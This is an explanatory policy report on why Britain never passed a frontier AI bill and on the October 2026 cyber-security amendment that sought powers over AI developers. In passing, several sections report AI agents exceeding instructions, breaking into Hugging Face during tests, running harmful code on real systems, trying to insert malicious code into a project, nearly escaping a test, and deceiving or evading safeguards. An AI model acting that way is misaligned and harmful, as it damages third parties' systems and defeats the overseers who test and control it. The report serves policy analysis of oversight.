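Two British governments in a row accepted that the country would probably need a law on frontier models, but neither introduced one. The Conservatives wanted to understand the risks better first. Labour promised a frontier AI bill in 2024, then kept postponing it. Press reports attributed the first long delay to Donald Trump's return to the White House. Ministers later decided to cover AI safety and copyright in one larger bill, but could not find a workable answer on copyright. When Keir Starmer left office in July 2026, the government had still not introduced a bill.

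### The Conservatives' conditions for a law

In March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote in its foreword, "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation". She argued that legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses. DSIT also thought that rigid legal requirements would make it harder to keep up with the technology.

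DSIT expected to pass one modest law "when parliamentary time allows", requiring existing regulators to have due regard to the white paper's five principles. The law would have placed no duty on the companies building the models, and DSIT was ready to drop it if regulators applied the principles well without it.

Businesses had told DSIT that the lack of common AI rules created uncertainty and could itself stifle innovation, but later ministers tended to discuss a law mainly as a threat to growth.

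By November 2023, when he had just reached the agreement on testing at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak thought "binding requirements" would likely be needed. But he wanted to move quickly without laws for the time being, according to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

His government explained its position most fully three months later, in its response to the consultation on the white paper. In that response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers themselves set out much of the case for a law. They wrote that general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that a flaw in one model could cause harm across the economy. They accepted that the companies' commercial incentives might not match the public good. They also expected voluntary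 arrangements to become harder to manage as more companies built such models.

DSIT illustrated the problem of responsibility with a hypothetical accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. A British company built the tool on a foreign company's foundation model, which was trained on biased employment data. If a rejected candidate brings a discrimination claim, the law tends to hold the accountancy firm liable, although it did not help build the model.

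Ministers therefore expected to place duties on the few developers of the most powerful models. They would identify those models by the computing power used in training and by tests of what the models could do. But they warned that a law passed too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. The government would consider legislating only if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
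- it had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- a law could reduce the risks significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition

All five conditions had to hold, so a single company's refusal to submit a model would not have been enough. Each condition depended on the government's own judgement, which left ministers a great deal of discretion. Narayan's condition of August 2026 was close to the first of the five but less precise than the full list.

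DSIT left some basic questions open, including how to enforce a law and when it might be necessary to pause a model's development. It promised discussion papers on them, but Sunak lost the general election five months later. His government never introduced an AI bill, although Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) mentions persistent rumours that it had been working on one, which many people expected to make the developers' voluntary commitments compulsory.

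### Labour's promise

Labour had taken a firmer position in opposition. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, planned a statutory code that would require companies to share their test data, according to Edwards and Bond in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

Labour's manifesto for the July election contained a single sentence on the subject, in its chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*. Labour promised "binding regulation" of the few companies building the most powerful models, to ensure that they developed AI safely, and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The sentence followed a plan for a new office that would help regulators update their rules and approve products faster, so Labour presented AI safety as part of its programme for growth from the beginning.

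The King's Speech sets out the laws a government plans for the coming session of Parliament. The speech of 17 July 2024 was less definite about AI than the manifesto had been. According to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for imposing duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

The promise to regulate had become a promise to look for the right way to do it. The official text names nearly 30 planned bills in brackets next to the sentences that announce them, but it names no bill next to the sentence on AI. The planned bills included ones on football governance, bus services and aviation fuel.

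The omission surprised people. Euronews (2024) reported that the King was widely expected to announce a law similar to the EU AI Act. Taylor Wessing expected a less comprehensive law, but found few details of what it might cover.

### What the bill was meant to do

Kyle, by then technology secretary, described the bill at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024. He said Britain's voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The bill would make such agreements with leading developers legally binding.

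The bill would also have turned AISI into an arm's-length body, which the government funds but ministers do not run from day to day. Kyle said this would give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". Andy Burnham's later decision to put AISI in the Cabinet Office was almost the opposite.

Reports of the same speech differ on when Kyle said he would present the bill. Tech Monitor reported that it would be in the current parliamentary session, while Slashdot reported that it would be in the current parliament. The session ended in spring 2026, but the parliament can last until 2029. If Slashdot's version is right, the government could still introduce the bill and keep that part of Kyle's promise, although he had also spoken of legislating within a year.

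The bill would have changed little for a company that was already cooperating. Kyle told MPs in December that developers would not face stricter safety-testing conditions once the voluntary framework became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). He wanted to avoid "over-regulation". The main practical effect would have been to stop companies from withdrawing. Anthropic would probably have had to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI in September 2026, if the law covered updates to existing models.

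Other official statements from that winter were less clear about how much would be compulsory. The government agreed with the Commons science committee that Britain needed a law specific to AI, and said it would consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But in the same response, it said the purpose of giving the institute a legal basis was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Early in 2025, a Treasury minister's *FST letter on AI governance* repeated the commitment to make the institute a statutory body but did not mention compulsory testing.

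These statements are compatible if the bill was to cover developers' duties and AISI's legal status separately. They could also mean that ministers had not yet decided what AISI would be able to demand. While the government was drafting the bill, the Tony Blair Institute, which supported legislation, warned that there was no consensus on which risks were most pressing. Also, no one knew what future models would be able to do or how best to test them.

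### The postponements

| When | What people expected of the bill | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A law within a year | The voluntary agreements worked but needed legal force |
| February 2025 | Nothing before the summer | Ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration, according to press reports |
| June 2025 | A wider bill in the next parliamentary session | Ministers wanted to cover copyright as well as safety |
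| December 2025 | Probably no bill at all | Ministers hoped to address AI harms in other ways |
| May 2026 | No frontier AI bill followed the new King's Speech | Work on compulsory testing lapsed in Starmer's last months, according to a later press report |

Ministers had planned to publish a short bill before Christmas 2024 requiring companies to hand over large models for testing, according to Courea (2025), in *No hard proposals' UK bill was delayed by Trump re-election*, a Guardian report of 25 February. Three Labour sources told the newspaper that the bill would not reach Parliament before the summer, reportedly because the government wanted to align itself with Trump's administration on AI.

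American policy had changed sharply. In its 2024 response, DSIT had said that countries were moving towards binding measures, citing the mandatory reporting rules that the United States was exploring. Trump revoked the executive order behind those rules on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A month later Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration.

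The second delay followed a dispute over developers' use of copyrighted text, images and music to train AI models. In December 2024 the government had proposed allowing this unless the copyright owners opted out, which angered writers, musicians and publishers. The House of Lords then spent much of spring 2025 trying to add protections for them to a separate bill on data.

In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now planned a "comprehensive" AI bill covering copyright as well as safety, and that it would not be ready before the next King's Speech. The short safety bill thus became part of a much harder negotiation, because a copyright settlement would affect publishers, musicians and AI companies across the country, whereas only a few developers had to accept the terms of compulsory testing.

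That settlement never came. Only 3% of consultation respondents supported the government's preferred option, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*. The government dropped the option without choosing another and said it would gather more evidence on several alternatives, including a narrower exception for uses such as scientific research, and a broad exception under which developers would pay a licence fee or levy.

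Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025. Pinsent Masons' *‘Workable’ AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy ‘reset’* reports that she and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told a Lords committee they had yet to find workable ways for copyright owners to opt out of AI developers' use of their work and to see what developers had used. Alastair Shaw, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told the Law Gazette that he expected no copyright legislation before the end of 2026.

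By then the wider bill was already in doubt. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) cites a Politico report that an AI bill looked very unlikely, and adds that Kendall had all but confirmed this early in December. The headline calls the bill "scrapped", but the article describes Kendall's position as just short of a formal cancellation.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 gave ministers a chance to start again with a new programme, but no frontier AI bill followed.

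### Compulsory testing under Starmer

Interest in compulsory testing continued after the bill was abandoned. On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that Starmer's ministers had explored making companies submit models for testing before launch, but that the work lapsed in his last months in office. Nine days earlier, news had emerged of a refusal involving Mythos 5.1, the kind that compulsory testing would have dealt with.

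"Explored" may mean anything from an early discussion to a detailed plan, and it does not mean that ministers had agreed to legislate. But if the account is right, they were not satisfied with voluntary testing, even after Kendall played down the prospects of a bill. In that case, the government had probably already stopped working on a law when Narayan told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee on 8 July that one might eventually follow.

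The change of prime minister may have made the work harder to revive, since DSIT, the department responsible for the bill, no longer existed. Burnham was also willing to abandon Starmer's projects. He scrapped Starmer's plans for digital identity cards, as Dunlop and Rutter had thought likely in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*. But the work on testing had lapsed before Burnham arrived, so his reorganisation cannot be the original cause.

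### Which explanation fits best?

American policy is the best-supported explanation for the delay in early 2025. Three people briefed on the plans gave the Guardian a consistent account of the timetable, and Britain's decision in Paris the same month also supports this explanation. But the sources were anonymous, and American policy cannot explain everything. Joe Biden was still president when ministers left the bill out of the July 2024 programme. The day after Trump's election victory, Kyle promised to legislate, so he evidently did not see the result as an immediate obstacle.

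A simpler problem may have contributed to the early delay: the government had not decided what its bill should say, which would have made it more likely to put the bill off when an ally objected. The words "no hard proposals" in the Guardian's headline suggest that the bill was far from ready. The Tony Blair Institute's warning points to one reason, which is that DSIT had asked many of the same questions a year earlier without settling them.

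Growth policy is hard to separate from relations with Washington, because most of the companies a law would bind are American and Britain wanted their investment. Writing in the New Statesman, Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman (2025), who study responsible technology, thought the government feared "hobbling a potential cash cow". In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, Critch and Luke also link the refusal to sign in Paris to the government's main aim of raising economic growth.

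Neither article offers inside evidence of why ministers delayed the bill. Growth was already Labour's first priority when the party promised to regulate, so that priority cannot by itself explain why Labour changed course. But it may explain why ministers gave way so easily once the United States had turned against regulation. They stood to lose investment immediately, whereas a testing law would help only if a company refused to cooperate.

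Copyright explains much of the delay after June 2025, but little of the earlier failure to publish a short bill. Testing can be made compulsory without settling who gets paid for training data. Ministers chose to combine the two subjects and could have separated them again when the copyright negotiations stalled. The Guardian's account of Starmer's last months suggests that some ministers tried to separate them.

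Lack of parliamentary time is the weakest explanation. The session that began in July 2024 lasted almost two years, and the planned bill was short. Parliament also found time for the other pledge in the manifesto's sentence on AI, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. A crowded timetable can delay a bill by months, but ministers decide which bills go first.

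Ministers may also have believed that voluntary testing worked. Kyle said so in public, and Narayan was still pointing to AISI's broad access in the summer of 2026. But Kyle held this view while promising to make the agreements binding, so it was not a reason to drop the bill, though it did make delay seem safe. As long as the leading companies kept sending their models to AISI, each postponement did no visible harm, and nobody had to explain what Britain would do if a company stopped.

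The government was also already in the habit of regulating how people use AI rather than how companies build it. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of Britain's approach, traces this to the "pro-innovation" strategy that had emerged by 2022, which avoided regulating the technology directly. The frontier AI bill would have been an exception to that approach, even in the mild form Kyle described, so ministers could abandon it without changing anything else.

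Ministers therefore probably delayed the bill because it was unfinished, they saw little immediate need for it and they did not want a quarrel with the US government. The decision to add copyright then extended the delay from months to years. None of this required ministers to decide firmly against regulation, which may be why they could keep describing a law as possible.

Until the refusals of September 2026, the problem Kyle's bill was meant to solve had been hypothetical. In October ministers sought powers relating to AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but they did not revive Kyle's bill. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers to obtain models among the gaps in Britain's framework, two years after Kyle had promised to make the testing agreements binding.

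## What powers has the government sought since August 2026?

Since August 2026, ministers have asked Parliament for one set of legal powers over AI developers, through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill aims to protect essential services such as hospitals, electricity and water. A critic says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. The amendment would not make developers submit every frontier model to AISI before release. The bill was still in Parliament at the end of November. Most of what Narayan announced that autumn needed no new law.

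### Proposals in August and September

The government began looking for additions to the bill after it had passed the Commons and reached the Lords. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on 25 August that one option was a ban on buying from risky vendors. Such a ban would bind the British buyer, so it could work even against a foreign supplier that ignored British law. By 4 September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

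Some members of both Houses had wanted to go further. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency (*Alex Sobel's amendment*). In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed bringing AI products and services within the bill (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Peers were still calling for an AI "kill switch" in early September (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The other half of the problem, according to that article, was British companies' reliance on foreign technology. That reliance would also limit a kill switch, because closing a British data centre would not stop a model running on servers in the United States.

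In his Commons statement of 7 September, Narayan warned MPs about agents that exceed their instructions. But he believed existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, which is an argument for better practice at least as much as for new powers.

A month later, on 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

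### What Narayan announced on 12 October

Four days after that article, Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He added that the government would not rely on law alone. This was firmer than his August promise to look at regulation if circumstances changed, but he still did not say what would make a law necessary.

Narayan compared the moment to the 1830s. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that laws need expert institutions to enforce them. Britain has the opposite problem with frontier AI, because AISI has the specialists but, unlike the factory inspectors, has no legal right to enter the premises.

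Narayan gave Parliament the details in a written statement the same day. Only one of the measures involved changing the law.

| Measure | What the government said it would do | New duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Use frontier AI to find and fix weaknesses in more government systems | None |
| Incidents involving AI agents | Plan how to respond when agents cause serious harm | None yet |
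| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Consider stronger protection against AI cyber-attacks and loss of control | Possible |
| Verification | Explore how British hardware expertise could help check claims about AI systems | None yet |
| International work | Help shape technical standards, and make AI a focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | None |
| AI Taskforce | Lead the government's wider work on AI | None |

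**Cyber defence** was the most developed measure. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of computer code belonging to 18 departments. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls them "potential" vulnerabilities, and neither document says how serious they were. The programme helps the government defend itself against attackers who use AI, but it does not control the models those attackers use.

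**Incident response.** The National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport were working on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. There was some support for this warning from the summer, when harmful code from one of Anthropic's test models ran on real systems within about an hour.

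A response team would need to identify the model responsible, see its records and have it stopped, and would often depend on the developer for all three. Narayan described early plans and did not say whether anyone in government would be able to order a developer to help.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the failed attempt during AISI's July tests to get malicious code into a real software project. If organisations report near misses, others can fix the same weakness before it causes harm.

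The government had not decided who would have to report near misses. The bill's duties fall mainly on essential services and their suppliers, so a reporting rule based on them would cover a water company whose AI agent nearly shut off a pump, but might not cover a developer whose agent nearly escaped from a test. The summer's incidents happened in tests. Ministers would also have to decide how serious a near miss must be before it has to be reported. Agents often attempt things they are not supposed to do, and a regulator that received a report of every attempt would struggle to find the important ones.

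**The AI Taskforce.** Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce, which leads what Narayan called the "wider scheme of work". Narayan did not announce any legal powers for the taskforce. It reports directly to Burnham, so it may be able to settle disagreements between departments. That would be useful because the work on agent incidents alone involves two departments and the National Cyber Security Centre.

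He also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but no British law would have let him enforce this.

### How the bill treats suppliers

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). The Bill updates 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, including energy, transport, health care and drinking water, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents.

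The case for the bill was originally about ordinary hacking. In the Lords debate of 14 July 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the argument was that criminals and hostile states had attacked more than 600,000 British businesses in the previous year. AI was mentioned as one of the technologies that had made the country more efficient.

The bill brings several new groups under the rules, including data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "load controllers", which manage the flow of electricity to devices such as car chargers. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the threshold for load controllers as 300 megawatts. None of these groups covers AI developers as such.

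A developer is more likely to come in as a **critical supplier**. The government's own examples, which Travers Smith quotes, are companies that provide diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies. Under the bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier if four things were true:

1. The company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the rules already cover.
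2. It relies on computer networks or information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential service.
4. The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on everyday life in Britain.

In February Narayan told MPs that the bill used company size as one proxy for risk, though an imperfect one, and that the critical supplier provisions could bring in smaller companies (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). Several regulators could designate the same company as a critical supplier, so the bill requires them to coordinate. Otherwise, a developer whose model was used by hospitals, power companies and water companies could face three separate decisions.

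How easily the test applies to a frontier developer depends on how it supplies its model:

- **Direct supply.** A hospital group buys an AI system from the developer to decide which patients need urgent care, and the system runs on the developer's servers. If an attack on those servers would stop the hospitals from working properly, all four conditions could be met.
- **Supply through another company.** A power company reaches the same model through a cloud provider. The cloud provider is the direct supplier, so the developer has a reasonable argument that it is not one.
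- **An open-weight model.** A water company downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. The developer may not know that the water company exists, and an attack on the developer's systems would not affect the water supply.

None of the four conditions depends on how dangerous the model is, unlike the EU's test for systemic risk. A developer could qualify as a critical supplier if a hospital depended on its old, fairly weak model, but not by building a new model with exceptional hacking skills that no essential service used.

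### The October amendment

Ministers tabled their AI amendment on 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Telecompaper says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Regulations and consultation with industry were to follow.

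*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary for UnHerd, describes much broader powers. In Smith's account, the government would have very wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, and politicians could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply.

The two accounts can both be accurate. Investigators would need to see records and run tests to find out why an agent broke into a hospital network, and they would need some way of dealing with a company that refused. The accounts differ on when the government could use these powers. Telecompaper's suggests a response to incidents, while Smith's suggests that ministers could act before anything had gone wrong, which would make the amendment a much more significant change.

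Smith writes that a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its AI model, or built something on its open-weight model. That is plausible if the developer sells directly to the energy company, but harder to reconcile with the original four conditions if the company has only downloaded an open-weight model, unless the amendment changes them. If ministers intend to cover such models, they will need to explain what a developer should do about copies it no longer controls.

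Smith says the powers would reach companies anywhere in the world. Travers Smith notes that the rest of the bill also covers organisations that serve Britain from abroad, and the EU AI Act applies to foreign developers in the same way. Britain has few frontier developers of its own, so it could not cover frontier AI without including foreign companies.

Enforcement would be uneven. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London and customers across the UK, so they would find a British order hard to ignore. A Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models may have neither, and the government would have few ways to make it comply.

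The bill as introduced set maximum fines for the most serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is slightly above the EU's maximum for general-purpose models. Smith mentions sanctions under the AI clause but gives no amounts, so the same maximums may not apply.

Much depends on the regulations (secondary legislation) that ministers write under powers an Act gives them. Parliament can usually approve or reject regulations but cannot amend them. Consulting industry before making regulations lets developers and essential services object to unworkable rules, but it is a weaker check on ministers than detailed limits in the Act.

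Telecompaper reports that the government would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A developer handing over details of a model's weaknesses would want to know who could receive them. The limit would still allow sharing with EU countries and with the United States, which belongs to the Five Eyes.

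The promised consultation will probably have to settle the most important questions: which developers count as suppliers, what counts as an AI incident, and whether ministers can order tests before one occurs. Narayan's October statement suggests the consultation will also cover near misses and how AI-driven risks spread between organisations. He said the government would work through its proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

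### Did ministers act "quietly"?

Smith complained mainly about the lack of scrutiny. The government had added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it.

The word "quietly" is only partly fair. A week before tabling the amendment, Narayan had announced in a speech, a press release and a statement to both Houses that ministers were considering changes to the bill because of AI. But he talked about reporting near misses and learning from incidents, and did not mention inspecting or punishing companies, so even someone who had followed his announcements closely could have been surprised by powers as wide as those Smith describes.

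Smith was too pessimistic about the timetable, because the Commons also has to consider the Lords' changes to a bill. MPs did so on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). But they had to consider a long list of changes at once. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a vote that day on whether to reject Lords Amendment 108, and the high number is a rough indication of how much the Lords had changed. The Commons had done most of its detailed examination of the bill months before the AI clause existed.

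Peers defeated the government twice on the bill in October, voting for regular reviews of whether the legislation was fit for purpose and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Neither defeat was about the AI clause itself, but regular reviews would suit it because ministers were seeking flexible powers over a fast-changing technology.

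In its report of 16 November, the Lords National Resilience Committee said the bill would provide useful basic requirements but that "its scope is limited". It wanted ministers to widen the rules and ensure regulators had the resources to enforce them. Martin noted that the bill leaves out most of the public sector, so the duties on essential services would not cover many public bodies that use AI.

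The committee's concern about resources applies especially to AI. A water regulator knows about pumps and treatment works but would need a lot of help to examine a frontier model. AISI has the expertise, but if it carried out compulsory tests for regulators, developers could become warier of sharing models with it voluntarily.

The bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter. Both Houses have to agree on the same text before the bill can receive Royal Assent, the formal approval that makes it an Act. Consultation and regulations come after that, so AI developers are unlikely to have to do anything under the new clause before 2027.

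### How the amendment differs from compulsory testing

Peter Kyle's abandoned frontier AI bill would have made developers' testing agreements with AISI binding. The October amendment instead starts with the services people depend on and works back to their suppliers, which affects which models the government would see and when.

| | Power over suppliers to essential services | General duty to submit frontier models |
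|---|---|---|
| Why the rules apply | An essential service depends on the developer | The model is among the most capable |
| When the government sees the model | Probably after a service has started to use it | Before release |
| New model that only consumers use | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Older model in a hospital | Covered if the hospital depends on it | Probably not covered |
| Prototype the developer never releases | Probably not covered | Covered only if the law extends to internal use |

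Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to AISI. If the amendment had been in force then, the government might have been able to demand tests, but only after showing that an essential service depended on Anthropic. Anthropic would not have had to wait for the results unless the regulations also required developers to give notice of new models. Kyle's bill, if it had covered updated models, would have required Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1 based on its capabilities alone.

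The supplier approach would also have missed most of the summer's incidents. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was not being supplied to anyone, and Hugging Face is not an essential service such as a hospital or power company. Ministers could try to use the regulations to cover such cases, by treating an AI incident as a reason to investigate any developer that also supplied an essential service. A company such as OpenAI might then have to answer questions about an accident unrelated to its work for British utilities. It would probably object, with some justification, that this stretched a law about essential services too far.

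In other cases the supplier approach is better. Pre-deployment tests cover a model on its own or in a simulated network, so they cannot show what happens when a power company connects the model to old control software, gives it broad permissions and leaves it running at night. A regulator with powers over both the operator and the developer could examine the whole arrangement, and could do so again if the operator changed something long after release.

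The two kinds of power could coexist, one covering dangerous models before release and the other covering dangerous uses afterwards. They would also be easier to defend separately, because a duty limited to essential services fits Britain's existing system of regulation, whereas a general testing duty would be new.

Neither is a power to stop a model. Sobel's amendment would have allowed ministers to order a shutdown in an emergency, even if nobody had broken a rule. Smith describes the October clause in terms of inspection, testing and sanctions. A large enough fine might persuade a developer to withdraw a model, but this takes time, and an emergency involving AI agents could be over in hours. The bill also contains a separate power to give directions. An amendment on the August list from the cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, ties these directions to "particular circumstances involving a risk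 to national security interests". They might be quicker in an emergency, if they could apply to the developer.

### Is this the law that Narayan held in reserve?

Narayan had proposed nothing specific in August, but eleven weeks after Narayan's Reuters interview, ministers were asking Parliament for powers over AI companies. If Smith's account of those powers is right, British ministers would for the first time be able to require a frontier developer to have its models tested, though only if the developer supplied an essential service.

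But ministers linked the amendment to essential services and AI incidents, not to a failure of voluntary testing. When AISI lost access in September, they negotiated. Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with the developers and the American government to keep AISI's access, including at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI companies that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. AISI regained access under another voluntary arrangement, which the companies remained free to leave.

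The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report three weeks after ministers tabled the amendment and still listed access to models as a gap, so it evidently did not think the amendment had solved the problem.

The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November. Number 10 published the four-page letter the next day, without a reply from the prime minister. A week later Reynolds publicly rejected compulsory testing, while the bill containing the government's own AI clause was waiting to become law.

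## What do MPs and researchers want put into law?

MPs and researchers have asked for much wider powers than those in the October clause. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants rules that apply to a frontier model from its training to the aftermath of an accident. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent data and AI research group, wants a regulator that can demand access to models and set conditions for their release. The Tony Blair Institute proposed a narrower law in 2024, while Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, wants one that covers AI in every sector. They disagree about who should enforce the rules, which systems the rules should cover, and whether developers should have to submit to tests or prevent harm.

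### The committee's ten gaps

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes an economic case for regulation, arguing that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition politics. Using OECD estimates, the committee says AI could produce up to £38 billion in extra output each year, though the bottom of the range would be nearer £12 billion. Both figures measure the effect of AI, not of regulation. They indicate how much output might be lost to mistrust, but don't establish whether a law would prevent that loss.

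The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence from three panels on 13 October. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left over safety concerns, and the committee then put their evidence to the companies, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The witness list in its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) includes policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, followed by AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and two senior civil servants.

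The report names ten gaps in British law, which fall into six groups.

**Setting acceptable risk.** UK law does not define which harms from frontier AI are unacceptable, or how likely a harm must be before a developer has to stop. The committee wants the government to decide both and answer to Parliament for its decisions. Developers now set their own thresholds and judge whether a model has reached them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and biological weapons.

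A former OpenAI researcher told MPs that an Anthropic employee put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5%, according to Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. A second-hand report of one person's guess is weak evidence of the real risk. But even if everyone agreed on the figure, British law would provide no standard for judging whether it was too high.

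The committee lists the lack of statutory powers to obtain models as a gap. The clearest evidence of this gap is Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Before the hearing, MPs also asked in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) whether companies should decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent tests. A power to demand models would be of limited use if developers could avoid it by classifying their models as not powerful enough to test.

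**Verifying safety claims.** The law does not require anyone independent to check a developer's safety claims, or require the developer to produce evidence of safety before release. Requiring that evidence would shift the burden of proof to developers. An unfinished AISI test would then be a reason to delay release, which it is not today.

AISI tried to confirm OpenAI's final safeguards on GPT-5.5 but could not, which supports both points. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, gave another example on 30 November, when he said Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redactions protect security, but outsiders cannot tell which ones do.

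**Controlling use inside the company.** The committee wants controls on training and on developers' internal use of models before release, including enforceable containment rules. The main evidence for this is the summer's break-ins, which all happened during tests.

AISI gave a further reason in its letter to Burnham of 29 November. It wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. AISI was highly uncertain but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. A developer could build several successive models this way before releasing any of them.

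**Stopping a release** Britain has no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a frontier model, as Narayan conceded in July, and no special safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee treats the second gap separately because a power to halt deployment would come too late once people had downloaded an open-weight model.

After an incident, developers have no AI-specific duty to report it, victims lack adequate routes to compensation, and employees who raise the alarm lack protection. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to the Hugging Face break-in and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

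Before the October hearing, Byrne's committee planned to ask companies whether they would accept having to report deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised copying and signs that human control was failing. A developer could observe all of these warning signs before anyone came to harm. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, sets its reporting deadlines mainly according to the harm caused.

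Existing law covers compensation for harm better than it covers the other gaps. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* summarises work by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which found several ways a person or business could be liable under English law for harm from AI. A doctor or lawyer might be liable for using AI without reasonable care. Product liability rules can make a producer pay even if it was not at fault. But a claimant usually has to trace the harm to a particular person or business, and with an AI agent the evidence may be on the developer's servers.

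### Should AISI become the regulator?

None of the three main proposals would make AISI the regulator. The committee describes the institute as a centre of expertise that has relied on voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talented staff, and it wants to protect both. It says government should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The Tony Blair Institute gives the fullest explanation for the separation. Companies work with AISI partly because it is a technical body, like the National Physical Laboratory or America's National Institute of Standards and Technology. A developer's engineers may speak frankly to a scientist who wants to understand a model, but they will probably consult a lawyer first if that scientist can recommend a fine.

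Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than private companies. Some of these recruits might not want to spend their time on inspections and enforcement cases.

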